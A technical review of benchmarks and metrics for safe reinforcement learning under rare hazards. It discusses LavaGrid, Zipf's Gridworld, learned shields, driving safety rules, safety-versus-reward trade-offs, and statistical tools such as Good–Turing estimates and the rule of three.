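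R2D2 is a form of deep Q-learning that learns from a replay buffer. It normally uses prioritized replay, which picks the most surprising steps more often. Chan and colleagues measured the effect of prioritization in another environment, Zipf's Playroom, where the agent handles 50 objects in a three-dimensional room. In a task that involved putting objects into boxes, R2D2 scored 0.44 on the ten rarest objects with prioritized replay and 0.36 without it. These results are medians of three runs, and Chan and colleagues cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the differences between algorithms.

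The weakness in rare cases also appears outside reinforcement learning. In a simpler Playroom task, an agent had to approach whichever of two objects was named, while an ordinary image classifier only had to pick left or right. Both were perfect under the training distribution. On rare objects, the agent scored 0.66 and the classifier 0.64, when guessing would give about 0.5.

The cases in Zipf's Gridworld are rare, but the agent can meet all of them in training. Since nothing on a map moves, it can succeed by memorizing a route to each target. The Playroom's box task comes closer to testing new cases. In training, the agent practiced putting only the ten most common objects into boxes and learned separately to lift the other 40. To put one of those 40 into a box, it had to combine the two skills in a way that training never required. IMPALA succeeded in 49% of episodes with the ten rarest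 objects, while guessing among the three objects and two boxes in the room would succeed in about 17%.

None of these tasks contains a catastrophe. Touching the wrong object brings no greater penalty than running out of time, so the agent has no incentive to be careful. The score of 0.24 shows that the agent rarely finds a rare target, but it doesn't measure how the agent would behave if some objects were dangerous.

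### A memory for rare experiences

An agent could store its few experiences of a rare case separately so that it can recall them later. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) adds such a store to IMPALA. Identifying which experiences are rare is difficult because the agent isn't given the frequency of each case.

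Their program finds out by giving the vision network an extra exercise. It distorts an image by adding noise and blacking out a rectangle, and the network learns to match the distorted copy to the original. The network soon gets good at this for common scenes. For each image, the program keeps a running average of the error ℓ:

average_new = β × average_old + (1 − β) × ℓ

Here β sets how much the past counts. Images with a persistently high average are probably rare, so the program copies them into the long-term store, together with the network's internal state at the time. When the agent reaches a similar situation, the program looks up the closest stored experiences and feeds a weighted average of the internal states saved with them back into the network.

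On a smaller version of Zipf's Gridworld, with ten maps of ten objects, the success rates were as follows:

| Method | Training | All cases equally likely | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 88.3% | 41.1% | 0.0% |
| IMPALA with a plain store | 92.9% | 51.2% | 25.0% |
| IMPALA with the rare-case store | 98.5% | 66.3% | 25.2% |

The gain in the middle column is large, and Fernandes and colleagues found that it came mostly from moderately rare cases. The last column is less informative than it looks because the rarest fifth of the ten maps and ten objects gives only four cases, two targets on each of two maps. A score of 25% probably means that the agent had learned one of them. When Fernandes and colleagues varied the number of memories the agent retrieves, the rare score was 0, 0, 49.9 and 24.9%, which fits an agent that learned none, none, two and one of the four. A plain memory store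 that ignored rarity did just as well on these four cases.

We can't compare these figures directly with the ones from 2022. Fernandes and colleagues had less computing power and could not reproduce the earlier results on 20 maps of 20 objects. In a three-dimensional task of their own, with seven maps of five objects, the new method scored 55.6% on rare cases and IMPALA scored 33.3%.

An agent that stores old cases, as ShieldPPO does with its table of fatal actions, is still relying on memory. To test what an agent does in a case it has never met, researchers have to exclude some cases from training.

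### Familiar lava on unfamiliar grids

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) did this with lava. Each 5×5 grid had one lava cell and one goal. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the lava and 0 if it reached neither within 50 steps. It saw the whole grid in one setting, while in the other it saw only the 3×3 block of cells around it and uncovered the rest as it moved.

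Kenton and colleagues trained an agent on a limited number of grids, then gave it a single attempt at each new one, with no further learning. They counted the new grids it solved separately from those where it entered the lava, and regarded running out of time as an acceptable failure.

A DQN trained on 1,000 grids learned them perfectly but still walked into lava on new ones. An earlier group had achieved perfect results on new grids in a similar setting, but it trained on 10,000. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know what an agent can do with far fewer.

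Two changes significantly reduced the catastrophes. The first was to train nine DQNs separately and average their estimates of each action's value. In one example, a single network gave the highest value to moving left into the lava, but the average of all nine did not. The second was to add a blocker, a classifier trained on the agent's past actions to recognize those that lead straight into lava. If the blocker rejected the agent's highest-valued action, the agent tried the next highest, and if it rejected every action, the episode ended.

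With more than 100 training grids, the DQN with a blocker solved fewer new grids than the DQN alone, probably because the blocker rejected too many safe moves. A test that counted only catastrophes would not have shown this.

The same kind of remedy failed in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues combined five PPO agents, but the group fell into lava about as often as a single agent did. They suspected the cause was the longer delay between a mistake and its consequence. On the small grids the agent is burned one step after its mistake, while in CoinRun it lands in the lava several steps after it jumps and can't turn back in midair.

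The five agents were still useful as an alarm. Each one estimated how much reward lay ahead, and Kenton and colleagues combined the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these estimates into a warning score:

U = αμ + βσ

The constants α and β set the weight of each part. Including the disagreement σ made it easier to predict a catastrophe one step ahead after training on only ten levels. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead or after training on more levels. An agent could use such a score to decide when to call for human help.

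Later tests on new driving maps also gave mixed results. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), agents used a pretrained vision-language model to anticipate collisions. On medium-difficulty maps they had not trained on, the catastrophe rate fell from 41% to 26%. On easy maps it was higher than the baseline's, at 35% compared with 30%, because the camera rarely showed a collision coming. In a racing task, the baseline crashed in 2% of test episodes and the new method in 8%, but the baseline had almost stopped moving on the new maps, where its average return was about 0.10, compared with about 40 in training.

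All the lava in Kenton and colleagues' grids looks the same and appears in every episode. Their experiment therefore tests whether an agent recognizes a common hazard in a new place, not whether it can recognize a new kind of hazard or one it has seen only once or twice.

### From an accident to a rule

A person can often see from one accident how to prevent many others. Shperberg and colleagues relied on this for the expert's safety rules in their highway simulation. Each rule forbids an action if the action and the current state together meet a certain condition.

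After each accident, at least one of the expert's rules had to forbid the mistake that caused it, and no rule could forbid a safe action. Shperberg and colleagues admitted that a human expert may forbid some safe actions, but thought this tolerable if the extra caution hardly affected the reward.

The most common accident was running into the car in front. To prevent it, the agent has to stay far enough back to stop in time if the other car brakes. The expert could draw on a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules, for the minimum gap:

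gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2c

Here v is the agent's speed and u is the speed of the car in front. The agent takes ρ seconds to react, during which it may accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the other car brakes at a rate of at most c.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second, the reaction time is one second, and all three rates are 5 meters per second squared. The minimum gap is 20 + 2.5 + 62.5 − 40, or 45 meters. At 30 meters per second, it is 65 meters. A rule based on this formula covers every combination of speed and distance, so an agent using it learns from a crash at one speed to avoid the same kind of mistake at another.

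Shperberg and colleagues call two mistakes equivalent if an accident caused by either one would lead the expert to write rules that also cover the other. Equivalence therefore depends on the expert as well as the hazards. A better expert may see that two accidents have the same cause and write one rule where another would write two. Equivalence also depends on what the agent can observe. "Never step onto lava" would be a perfect rule for LavaGrid, but the agent couldn't follow it because it can't see the lava.

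In the driving tasks, where a table of exact mistakes did not help, PPO with the expert's rules quickly reached a collision rate of almost zero. CPO did as well as PPO with the rules on a highway, but on a two-way road it converged to a policy that always hit oncoming cars.

Much of this success comes from what the expert already knew about braking and traffic. The comparison shows how useful such knowledge is after an accident, but it doesn't show that a learning algorithm could work out the rules alone. Shperberg and colleagues left an automatic version for future work.

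The published driving rules were incomplete too, because they didn't cover a car that suddenly changes direction when something hits it. In one episode, two other cars collided at an intersection, and the impact pushed one of them into the agent's path. Shperberg and colleagues took this as evidence that designers can't foresee every hazard and that agents have to learn from some accidents.

They expected the expert's work to shrink exponentially as new mistakes became scarce. That is plausible for a simulation with only six driving scenarios. If the frequencies of different kinds of accident followed a power law, new kinds would keep appearing for much longer.

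### What LavaGrid gives up

LavaGrid's one-hot encoding gives a learned shield almost nothing to generalize from, so an agent that is good at spotting resemblances would do no better there than one that only memorizes. A researcher who used LavaGrid to choose a driving agent might therefore pick one that learns to avoid deer, dogs and moose only after hitting one of each.

When hazards are similar, a researcher can't tell whether an agent avoided one by remembering it or by generalizing from another. Keeping some hazards out of training removes this ambiguity, because the agent can't remember hazards it has never met. But a test with only new hazards can't measure whether the agent remembers the old ones. An agent that handles most new hazards well might still repeat the same fatal mistake every thousand episodes.

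Generalization can also go wrong. For example, a driver who has learned to brake hard for a dog should not do the same on ice. An agent that treats every unfamiliar object as a threat may never reach its goal. A good test should therefore include hazards that look alike but need different responses.

The existing environments also tie rarity and similarity together:

| Environment | How often a hazard or task appears | How much the cases have in common |
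|---|---|---|
| LavaGrid | Rarely | Almost nothing |
| Zipf's Gridworld | From very often to very rarely | Rules and objects, but not routes |
| Kenton and colleagues' grids | In every episode | The hazard is always the same |
| Highway simulation | Often, with a few rarer accidents | Most accidents fall into a few types |

If an agent does well on the 5×5 grids and badly in LavaGrid, we can't tell whether the rarity of the hazards or their lack of resemblance caused the gap. Chan and colleagues had a similar problem in Zipf's Labyrinth, their third environment, which has 30 tasks arranged by type. Ranking the tasks in that order made whole groups of similar tasks rare together, so an agent with little practice on one task also had little practice on similar ones. They also trained agents on the reverse order to check that the results didn't depend on which groups were rare.

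### A proposal: hazards with adjustable similarity

An environment could let the researcher set rarity and similarity separately. The design below is an untested proposal based on LavaGrid.

In an example map, 42 tiles can hold lava, and each tile has 20 variants of lava, for a total of 840 hazards. Each episode has either no lava or one of these hazards, drawn from a power law. The agent can't see the lava but receives a 64-bit code that identifies the hazard. The 20 variants on a tile form a family because they make the same tile deadly.

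The program first creates a random model code for each family. To make the code for a variant, it goes through the model bit by bit, copying each bit with probability s and otherwise choosing 0 or 1 at random. Two variants of the same family then agree on any given bit with probability

s² + (1 − s²) ÷ 2 = (1 + s²) ÷ 2

The first term covers the case in which the program copied both bits from the model. In all other cases, the bits agree by chance half the time.

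| s | Bits that two variants of a family share, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 of 64 |
| 0.5 | 40 of 64 |
| 0.9 | 58 of 64 |
| 1 | 64 of 64 |

At 0, members of a family are no more alike than any other two hazards, much as in LavaGrid. At 1, they have identical codes and are effectively one hazard, so remembering and generalizing are the same. The interesting values lie in between, where an agent that keeps an exact table could need up to 840 accidents to learn every hazard, while one that recognized families perfectly would need at most 42.

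The researcher would train the agent on 15 variants from each family and keep the other five for the final test. Different kinds of agent should then give different results:

| Agent | Hazards it has burned on | New variants, s = 0 | New variants, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers exact mistakes only | Avoids them | Burns | Burns |
| Generalizes but forgets | May burn again | Burns | Avoids most |
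| Remembers and generalizes | Avoids them | Burns | Avoids most |
| Stands still | Never burns | Never burns | Never burns |

Counting the goals reached would show whether an agent is simply standing still. The column for s = 0 also provides a check on the environment. If an agent reaches its goal and avoids new hazards when s = 0 more often than its usual route would explain, it has found some other clue, such as the unfamiliarity of the code.

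To penalize careless generalization, the designer could add decoys, variants whose code resembles one family's but whose lava is on another family's tile. An agent that relied on the resemblance would avoid a safe tile and might step on the lava. The proportion of decoys would be a second setting, independent of s. Without decoys, the test would favor agents that assume similar codes always mean lava on the same tile.

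Other researchers have already used similarly adjustable test conditions. *DiffCVaR* (2026) tested robot navigation agents among 30 obstacles, more than in training, and separately among larger obstacles. With 30 obstacles, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent collided in 57.6% of runs and an agent using the new method in 7.8%, although the new method took almost three times as long to finish. These changes make familiar hazards harder to avoid without introducing unrelated ones.

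In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information*, Majumdar (2023) varied rarity in a version of Zipf's Gridworld with 400 environments, using 50 values of the exponent from 0 to 5. The agent isn't given the true exponent but starts with a weight for each value. The weight is 1 at an exponent of 2.5 and falls toward 0 on either side. Majumdar calculated a number β such that, for any learning method, the weight times the expected loss is at least β at some exponent. An agent that keeps its expected loss below β wherever the weight is at least ½ must therefore have an expected loss above 2β at some exponent with a lower weight.

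The same kind of trade-off probably applies to similarity. An agent built on the assumption that hazards resemble one another should do well when s is high and poorly when there are many decoys. Testing at one setting would mostly reward the agent whose assumptions happened to match the designer's, so researchers should report results over a range of settings. Five values of s and three exponents, with five runs of each combination, make 75 runs per algorithm, which is feasible on a small grid.

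The main objection to the proposal is that similarity between real-world hazards cannot be measured by counting shared bits. A dog and a deer look somewhat alike but behave differently in some ways, and an agent with a camera must first learn which features matter. Success with 64-bit codes would therefore be weak evidence of success with images. It is also unclear which value of s would correspond to a real road. Accident records could give a rough idea, since the more accidents a single rule would have prevented, the more their hazards have in common.

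## How to score safety against reward

Two simple policies can distort a test's ranking, whichever mistakes it counts. An agent that stands still makes no mistakes, so no other agent can beat it on any count of harm. An agent that walks straight to the goal and ignores danger can have the highest average return when hazards are rare.

Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 points, stepping onto lava loses 1000, and a detour that is always safe loses 2 to extra steps. If lava blocks the direct route in one episode out of 1,000, an agent that ignores it earns 8.99 on average, while one that always takes the detour earns 8.

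### When standing still is the better choice

Let G be the reward for reaching the goal, L the loss from stepping onto lava, p the chance that lava blocks the route, and W the total cost of waiting until the episode ends. An agent that can't tell dangerous episodes from safe ones can expect these returns:

walking: (1 − p)G − pL

standing still: −W

Walking is therefore better only if

p < (G + W) ÷ (G + L)

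LavaGrid's rewards are 10 and −1000, so if waiting carries no penalty, the break-even risk is 10 ÷ 1010, or about 1%. At a risk of 6%, the highest possible in the one-goal version, the expected reward for walking is 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 1000, or −50.6, so staying put is better unless the penalty for waiting exceeds 50.6.

If LavaGrid's step term is a penalty of at most 1, an agent would have to wait at least 51 steps to lose that much reward. Discounting also limits the loss from waiting. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 1 on every step forever adds up to only 10, although discounting shrinks the penalty for a later accident too.

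| Loss from lava | Cost of waiting | Break-even risk | Better choice at a 6% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0 | 1.0% | Stand still |
| 1000 | 20 | 3.0% | Stand still |
| 1000 | 60 | 6.9% | Walk |
| 100 | 0 | 9.1% | Walk |
| 10,000 | 60 | 0.7% | Stand still |

A benchmark has a trade-off if an agent can earn more only by accepting more harm. For agents that can't recognize danger, this trade-off exists below the break-even risk, where every extra crossing raises both the expected return and the expected number of accidents. Above it, there is no trade-off because standing still gives a higher return and fewer accidents.

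Far below the break-even risk, the trade-off between safety and reward barely affects the return. At a 6% risk with no penalty for waiting, however, an agent that recognized every hazard and walked around it without losing any reward would earn 10 points per episode, while an unskilled agent can do no better than stand still and earn 0.

A frequent hazard with a large penalty rewards skill, but it also encourages untrained agents to stop moving before they have learned anything, as most of the agents without a shield did in LavaGrid. One solution is to keep the penalty small enough that untrained agents continue to move, and to record accidents separately.

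### What each measure leaves out

Agents that behave very differently can have the same return. With LavaGrid's rewards and no penalty for waiting, an agent that burns once for every 100 goals it reaches has an average return of zero, and so does an agent that never moves.

Shperberg and colleagues therefore also plotted mistakes per step, calculated as total mistakes divided by total steps. But long idle episodes lower this rate. Suppose two agents each burn in six of 100 episodes. If one agent's episodes average 10 steps and the other's average 100 because it walks in circles first, the first makes 6 mistakes per 1,000 steps and the second makes 0.6. An agent that learned to reach the goal faster without becoming safer would appear to become less safe.

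Counting mistakes per episode removes this effect, although an episode spent waiting still counts as safe. A researcher could instead divide mistakes by the number of goals reached. For an agent that never moves, this gives zero divided by zero, which is reasonably left undefined because the agent has achieved nothing to compare its safety with.

Researchers should also split the total number of mistakes into first and repeated mistakes. A low number of repeats doesn't by itself show that an agent has learned to avoid hazards, because in a short test it may meet each hazard only once and have no chance to repeat a mistake.

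Whether harm during training matters depends on where the agent trains. Ray and colleagues expected developers to turn to real-world training because the real world, including how people interact with AI, is hard to simulate. Accidents during that training would hurt someone. Accidents in a simulator matter mainly as a sign of what the agent will do later.

The total number of accidents during training also doesn't show when they happened. An agent with 60 accidents in its first 100 episodes and none in the next 900 has the same total as one whose 60 accidents are spread evenly over all 1,000 episodes. The second agent is still having an accident about every 17 episodes when training ends.

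### Four invented agents

The agents and numbers in this example are invented. Each agent trains for 1,000 episodes. Lava blocks its route in 60 of them, with 20 different hazards appearing three times each. An episode lasts 10 steps if the agent reaches the goal, 5 if it burns and 100 if it waits. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −1000 for burning and 0 for waiting.

The reckless agent ignores danger, and the motionless agent never moves. The remembering agent keeps a table of the exact mistakes it has made and waits when the table blocks a move. In 10 episodes, the table wrongly blocks a safe move. The generalizing agent waits whenever a situation resembles one of its accidents. It avoids many hazards it has never met, but it waits in 100 safe episodes and sometimes forgets an old mistake.

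After training, the agents stop learning and face 60 episodes with familiar hazards and 60 with new ones.

| Measure | Reckless | Motionless | Remembering | Generalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached in training | 940 | 0 | 930 | 840 |
| Average return in training | −50.6 | 0 | −10.7 | −3.6 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 steps | 6.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 episodes | 60 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
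| First mistakes | 20 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Repeated mistakes | 40 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Later mistakes, familiar hazards | 60 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Later mistakes, new hazards | 60 | 0 | 60 | 12 |

The reckless agent reaches the most goals, and the motionless agent comes first or ties for first on every other measure. The remembering agent beats the generalizing agent on goals, repeated mistakes and familiar hazards, but does worse on return, total mistakes and new hazards. A researcher who reported only repeated mistakes would choose the remembering agent for a job in which new hazards kept appearing, even though it would run into each one.

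### Why one weighted score is not enough

The obvious way to settle the ranking is to combine goals and accidents into one score:

score = 10 × goals − penalty × accidents

But the penalty then decides the winner. These are the results for the same four agents, with exactly the same behavior in training:

| Penalty for each accident | Agent with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.5 | Reckless |
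| 2.5 to 112.5 | Remembering |
| 112.5 to 700 | Generalizing |
| More than 700 | Motionless |

Readers who see only the final scores can't tell that a different penalty would have changed the winner. The designers may also have chosen the penalty to make learning work, not because they thought an accident was as bad as 100 missed goals.

A weighted score can also miss the agent a designer would choose. Suppose a fifth agent reaches 870 goals with 16 accidents. It has fewer accidents than the remembering agent and reaches more goals than the generalizing one, so neither of them beats it on both counts. Yet no penalty gives it the highest score. At a penalty of 112.5, the other two tie at 7,050 points and the fifth agent has 6,900. At any other penalty, one of them is further ahead. A designer who could accept at most 18 accidents would choose the fifth agent, but would never find it by looking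 for the highest weighted score.

### Plotting return against harm

A graph can show the trade-off between safety and reward without deciding how much weight each should get. The horizontal axis shows harm, such as accidents per 1,000 episodes, and the vertical axis shows return without any penalty for accidents. The researcher trains the same algorithm with several penalties or cost limits and plots a point for each run. A point is on the frontier if no other point is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

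The return on the vertical axis has to exclude the penalty. Otherwise each accident would count twice, and a return of 5 would mean something different at each penalty setting. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) similarly used the same ground-truth score to compare simulated network defenders trained with different reward functions. The study used 25 training runs for each setting and tested each final policy for 1,000 episodes.

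Plotting reference policies makes such a graph much easier to read. In the invented example, the motionless agent has zero accidents and zero return, and the reckless agent has 60 accidents and a return of 9.4. An agent that recognized every hazard and went around it would have zero accidents and a return of 10.

The straight line between the first two points represents an agent that tosses a weighted coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to stand still or ignore danger. If it ignores danger in a third of the episodes, it has 20 accidents and a return of about 3.1. The remembering agent also has 20 accidents, but its return is 9.3. An algorithm whose points all lie on or below the line may have learned how often to move, but it does no better than an agent that can't recognize danger.

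Varying the limit would also test a claim by Shperberg and colleagues. They argue that agents trained with constrained methods either repeat mistakes or, if the limit is low enough, avoid them altogether, even if that means not moving. They make a similar argument about methods that limit risk. A curve with ten settings might show that there is nothing useful between these two extremes, which a result at one or two settings can't show.

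The graph should show individual runs as well as averages. In LavaGrid, PPO stood still in most runs and found the optimal policy in others, so its average return doesn't reflect how it behaved in any single run.

A better method, such as the safety rules that Shperberg and colleagues tested in the highway simulation, moves the agent up and to the left on the graph. Changing only the penalty usually moves the agent along a curve it could already reach.

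### The cliff experiments

*Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) made an agent more cautious without changing its rewards. Half of the agent's updates came from stored experiences. The replay favored actions whose rewards had varied widely, and it repeated their worst outcomes most often. This pushed the agent's value estimates for risky actions below their true values.

One of their tests was a grid of four columns and six rows. The agent started in the bottom right corner, the goal was in the top right corner, and the four tiles between them were a cliff. The reward was -12 for a fall, +10 for reaching the goal, and -1 for every other move. One move in ten went in a random direction, except that a move into the goal always succeeded.

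Ordinary Q-learning, the method behind the DQN but with a table instead of a network, learned to walk along the cliff's edge. With the altered replay, the agent walked farther from the cliff, and Szlak and Shamir described its expected return as slightly lower. The ordinary Q-learning agent would therefore rank first by return but second by falls.

They showed the learned routes as arrows on a map and did not report average returns or numbers of falls. As a rough estimate, if a slip is equally likely in all four directions, each step beside the cliff has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall, and walking past all four tiles has a 9.6% chance. Moving one column away removes most of that risk but adds two moves, which lowers the return by 2 points. Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on how bad a fall is, which the −12 in the reward function may not accurately reflect.

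In their other grid, certain moves earned 100 with probability 0.6 and lost 100 with probability 0.4. Each move gains 20 on average, so the direct route through them has the highest expected return. But an agent that makes two of them has a 64% chance of losing 100 at least once. Q-learning took the direct route, and the agent with altered replay went around those moves.

Szlak and Shamir also tried an older method with an adjustable level of caution. On the cliff grid, they raised the setting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and trained for 500,000 episodes. Every policy either walked along the edge or jumped off the cliff immediately. A very pessimistic agent may expect to slip so often on the way to the goal that it expects to lose fewer points by falling quickly than by taking a long walk at 1 point per move. A per-move penalty meant to get agents moving can therefore make a catastrophe attractive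 if the penalty for the catastrophe is too small.

The older method found a safe route in the grid with variable rewards but not on the cliff. A third method, which plans for the worst possible sequence of events, succeeded only on the cliff. In the variable-reward grid, every move went where the agent intended, so this method found no bad sequence to guard against. Testing on either grid alone would have given a misleading ranking of these two methods.

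### Measures that disagree in network defense

Safety measures can also conflict. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained teams of five agents to defend a simulated company network in 500-step episodes. The agents could restore a compromised machine, but doing so took it offline. Silva set a limit of 50 restorations per episode to represent the downtime a company might tolerate.

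Silva counted an episode as catastrophic if its average alert level was above 8, which Silva took as a sign that an attacker had compromised several machines. Silva also calculated CVaR, here the average return in the worst 10% of episodes, so higher is better.

The first three teams in the table used a multi-agent version of PPO and differed in the network that processed their observations. A graph network represents the connections between machines, and graph attention also learns how much weight to give each connection. The last row shows a reference policy that does nothing.

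| Team | Average return | Average of worst 10% | Catastrophic episodes | Episodes over the downtime limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | −3,937 | −6,226 | 1.5% | 100% |
| Graph network | −4,387 | −6,108 | 1.0% | 100% |
| Graph attention | −3,979 | −5,864 | 3.5% | 100% |
| Graph attention with cost limits | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Doing nothing | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% | 0% |

Among the first three, the plain network has the best average return, graph attention has the best CVaR, and the graph network has the fewest catastrophes. The plain network had catastrophes in only three episodes and the graph network in only one, with a single training run each, so their order on this measure could easily be due to chance.

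The results for graph attention are firmer evidence that the two safety measures can diverge. Its catastrophe rate was 6.3% in two longer training runs, compared with 3.5% in the shorter runs, but its CVaR was almost the same, at −5,848. CVaR averages the worst 10% of episodes, which is 60 out of 600. Only 21 episodes in the shorter runs were catastrophic, so at least 39 of the 60 were bad for other reasons, and they had a large effect on the average.

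Silva's results provide no evidence that the team with cost limits defended the network better than no defense at all, because doing nothing was at least as good on every measure in the table. Doing nothing had a slightly higher return, but this may be due to chance because Silva tested it for only 140 episodes. Silva considered the team with cost limits the most reliable because it exceeded the downtime limit in only 0.3% of episodes, while the teams without cost limits exceeded it every time.

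The coin-toss comparison leads to the same conclusion about return and downtime. Using the plain network in 5% of episodes and doing nothing in the rest would give about 16 restorations per episode and an average return of about −6,650. The team with cost limits had 15.5 restorations and a return of −6,992. The coin toss would exceed the downtime limit more often than the team, in about 5% of episodes, but a company could avoid this by always doing nothing and still have a higher return than the team.

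Silva also tested some of the teams against an attacker that kept learning. The return of the team with cost limits fell by at most 476 points, compared with 1,147 for the same network without them. Silva took this as a sign of robustness, but the test did not include the do-nothing policy. A team that seldom acts may lose less because it gives the attacker less to undo.

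## How to count hazards that almost never occur

Silva ranked two network-defense teams by their catastrophes, but one team had only three catastrophic episodes and the other had one. A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 episodes gives researchers even less to count, whichever measure of safety they use. But if the hazards' probabilities are known, a short calculation shows how many mistakes to expect and how many of them a perfect memory would prevent.

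### Expected first mistakes and the missing mass

Suppose that hazard i appears in each episode with probability pᵢ, whatever happened in earlier episodes. The chance that it stays away for n episodes is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. If the agent always falls victim to a hazard it has not met before, its chance of having made that first mistake by then is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding up all the hazards gives

expected first mistakes = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

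In LavaGrid, ShieldPPO's table guarantees that the agent never repeats a mistake, so it fails at most once on each hazard. An agent without memory fails every time a hazard appears, so over n episodes it makes n × Σ pᵢ mistakes on average, where pᵢ is the probability that hazard i appears in an episode.

The missing mass is the total probability of the hazards that have not yet appeared. Hazard i adds pᵢ to it if it has stayed away so far, and nothing otherwise, so the average is

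expected missing mass = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

If an episode contains at most one hazard, this is the risk that an agent with a perfect memory has a catastrophe in the next episode. The first sum also grows by this amount when n increases by one. For example, if the only hazard appears in 1% of episodes, the agent has a 63% chance of meeting it in the first 100 episodes, and the average risk in the next episode is 0.37%.

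### An example with 1,000 hazards

Now suppose that there are 1,000 unrelated hazards, at most one in an episode, which together appear in 6% of episodes. That is roughly how often LavaGrid's one-goal version contains lava. The hazards' probabilities are proportional to 1 divided by their rank, so the hazard with rank r has probability

p(r) = 0.06 ÷ (7.485 × r)

where 7.485 is the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/1000. The most common hazard appears about once in 125 episodes and the rarest about once in 125,000. Each one is fatal unless the agent remembers it.

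| Episodes | Mistakes without memory | Mistakes with perfect memory | Risk in the next episode with perfect memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 42 | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 600 | 239 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 799 | 0.25% |

These figures partly support the view that the aim should be to prevent repeated mistakes. After 10,000 episodes, memory has prevented 361 of 600 catastrophes and cut the risk by almost three-quarters. Memory also becomes more useful over time, because repeats make up 30% of the forgetful agent's mistakes over the first 1,000 episodes but 87% over 100,000. A fleet of cars that drives for years has more to gain from a shared record than a single car on its first trips.

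But counting only repeats would give the agent with a perfect memory a perfect score at every stage, even though it has had 239 catastrophes and has about an 80% chance of at least one more in the next 100 episodes. Its risk doesn't fall below 0.1% until about 170,000 episodes have passed, and by then it has made more than 900 first mistakes.

Memory helps more when a few hazards make up most of the risk. If ten equally likely hazards made up the same 6%, an agent with a perfect memory would almost certainly have met all ten within 10,000 episodes and would make no more mistakes. If the 1,000 hazards were equally likely, it would have made about 451 mistakes by then and would still face a risk of 3.3%. LavaGrid is closer to the ten-hazard case, because almost all of the lava that Shperberg and colleagues generate is red, and a table soon covers the lava along the agent's route. ShieldPPO's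 success in LavaGrid is therefore weak evidence that it would succeed in an environment with a heavier tail.

The probabilities are known only in an invented example, but a researcher can estimate the missing mass by counting the hazards that have appeared exactly once and dividing by the number of episodes, n. The expected count is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 episodes, which is almost the same as after n. In the example, about 162 hazards would have appeared exactly once in 10,000 episodes, so the estimate would be 1.6%.

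This is known as the Good–Turing estimate. It doesn't require a list of hazards in advance, but the researcher has to be able to tell hazards apart and record both those the agent avoided and those that killed it. LavaGrid's codes make both tasks easy, except for the rarest configurations, which share a code. On a road, the researcher would have to decide whether a deer and a dog count as one hazard or two, and the estimate would depend on that decision.

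### The rule of three

Often a test ends without a single failure. If the agent's true risk per episode is p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, an agent that gets through 1,000 episodes without a catastrophe may still have one in up to 0.3% of episodes, so the result rules out a risk of 1% but not one of 0.1%.

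If a hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each episode, and an agent fails every time it meets that hazard, a test of 10,000 episodes still has a 37% chance of showing no failures. A researcher needs about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. The median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall requires about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training took. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent by random testing, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36.

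Measuring a risk takes more episodes than detecting it. If a test is expected to produce k failures, the typical error in the estimated failure rate is about 1/√k of the rate. For an error of about 10%, a researcher needs around 100 failures, which takes about a million episodes if one episode in 10,000 fails.

The rule of three applies to independent episodes with a fixed policy, so a researcher should stop the agent's learning before the test. Training episodes without a failure are weaker evidence of safety, because the agent no longer uses the policy that produced the early ones. The test episodes also have to come from the same distribution as the ones the agent will face later, and the researcher has to detect any failures.

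We learn even less about the learning algorithm from a few training runs. Different runs of one algorithm can produce very different policies, as they did for PPO in LavaGrid, so thousands of test episodes with one policy are still a sample of one run. All five ShieldPPO runs in LavaGrid's three-goal version found the optimal policy. The approximation 3 ÷ n is too rough for so few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, on the failure rate across runs. It would take 59 successes in a row to bring that limit below 5%.

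### Testing rare hazards separately

The most direct remedy is to place the hazard in the episode deliberately, as Chan and colleagues did with the rarest fifth of the maps and targets in Zipf's Gridworld. Suppose a hazard appears in one episode out of 10,000, and the agent survives it in all 100 episodes staged to include it. By the rule of three, the agent's chance of failing when it meets the hazard is at most about 3%. Multiplying by the hazard's frequency gives a risk of at most about three in a million per ordinary episode. Ordinary testing would need a million episodes without a failure to support the same claim.

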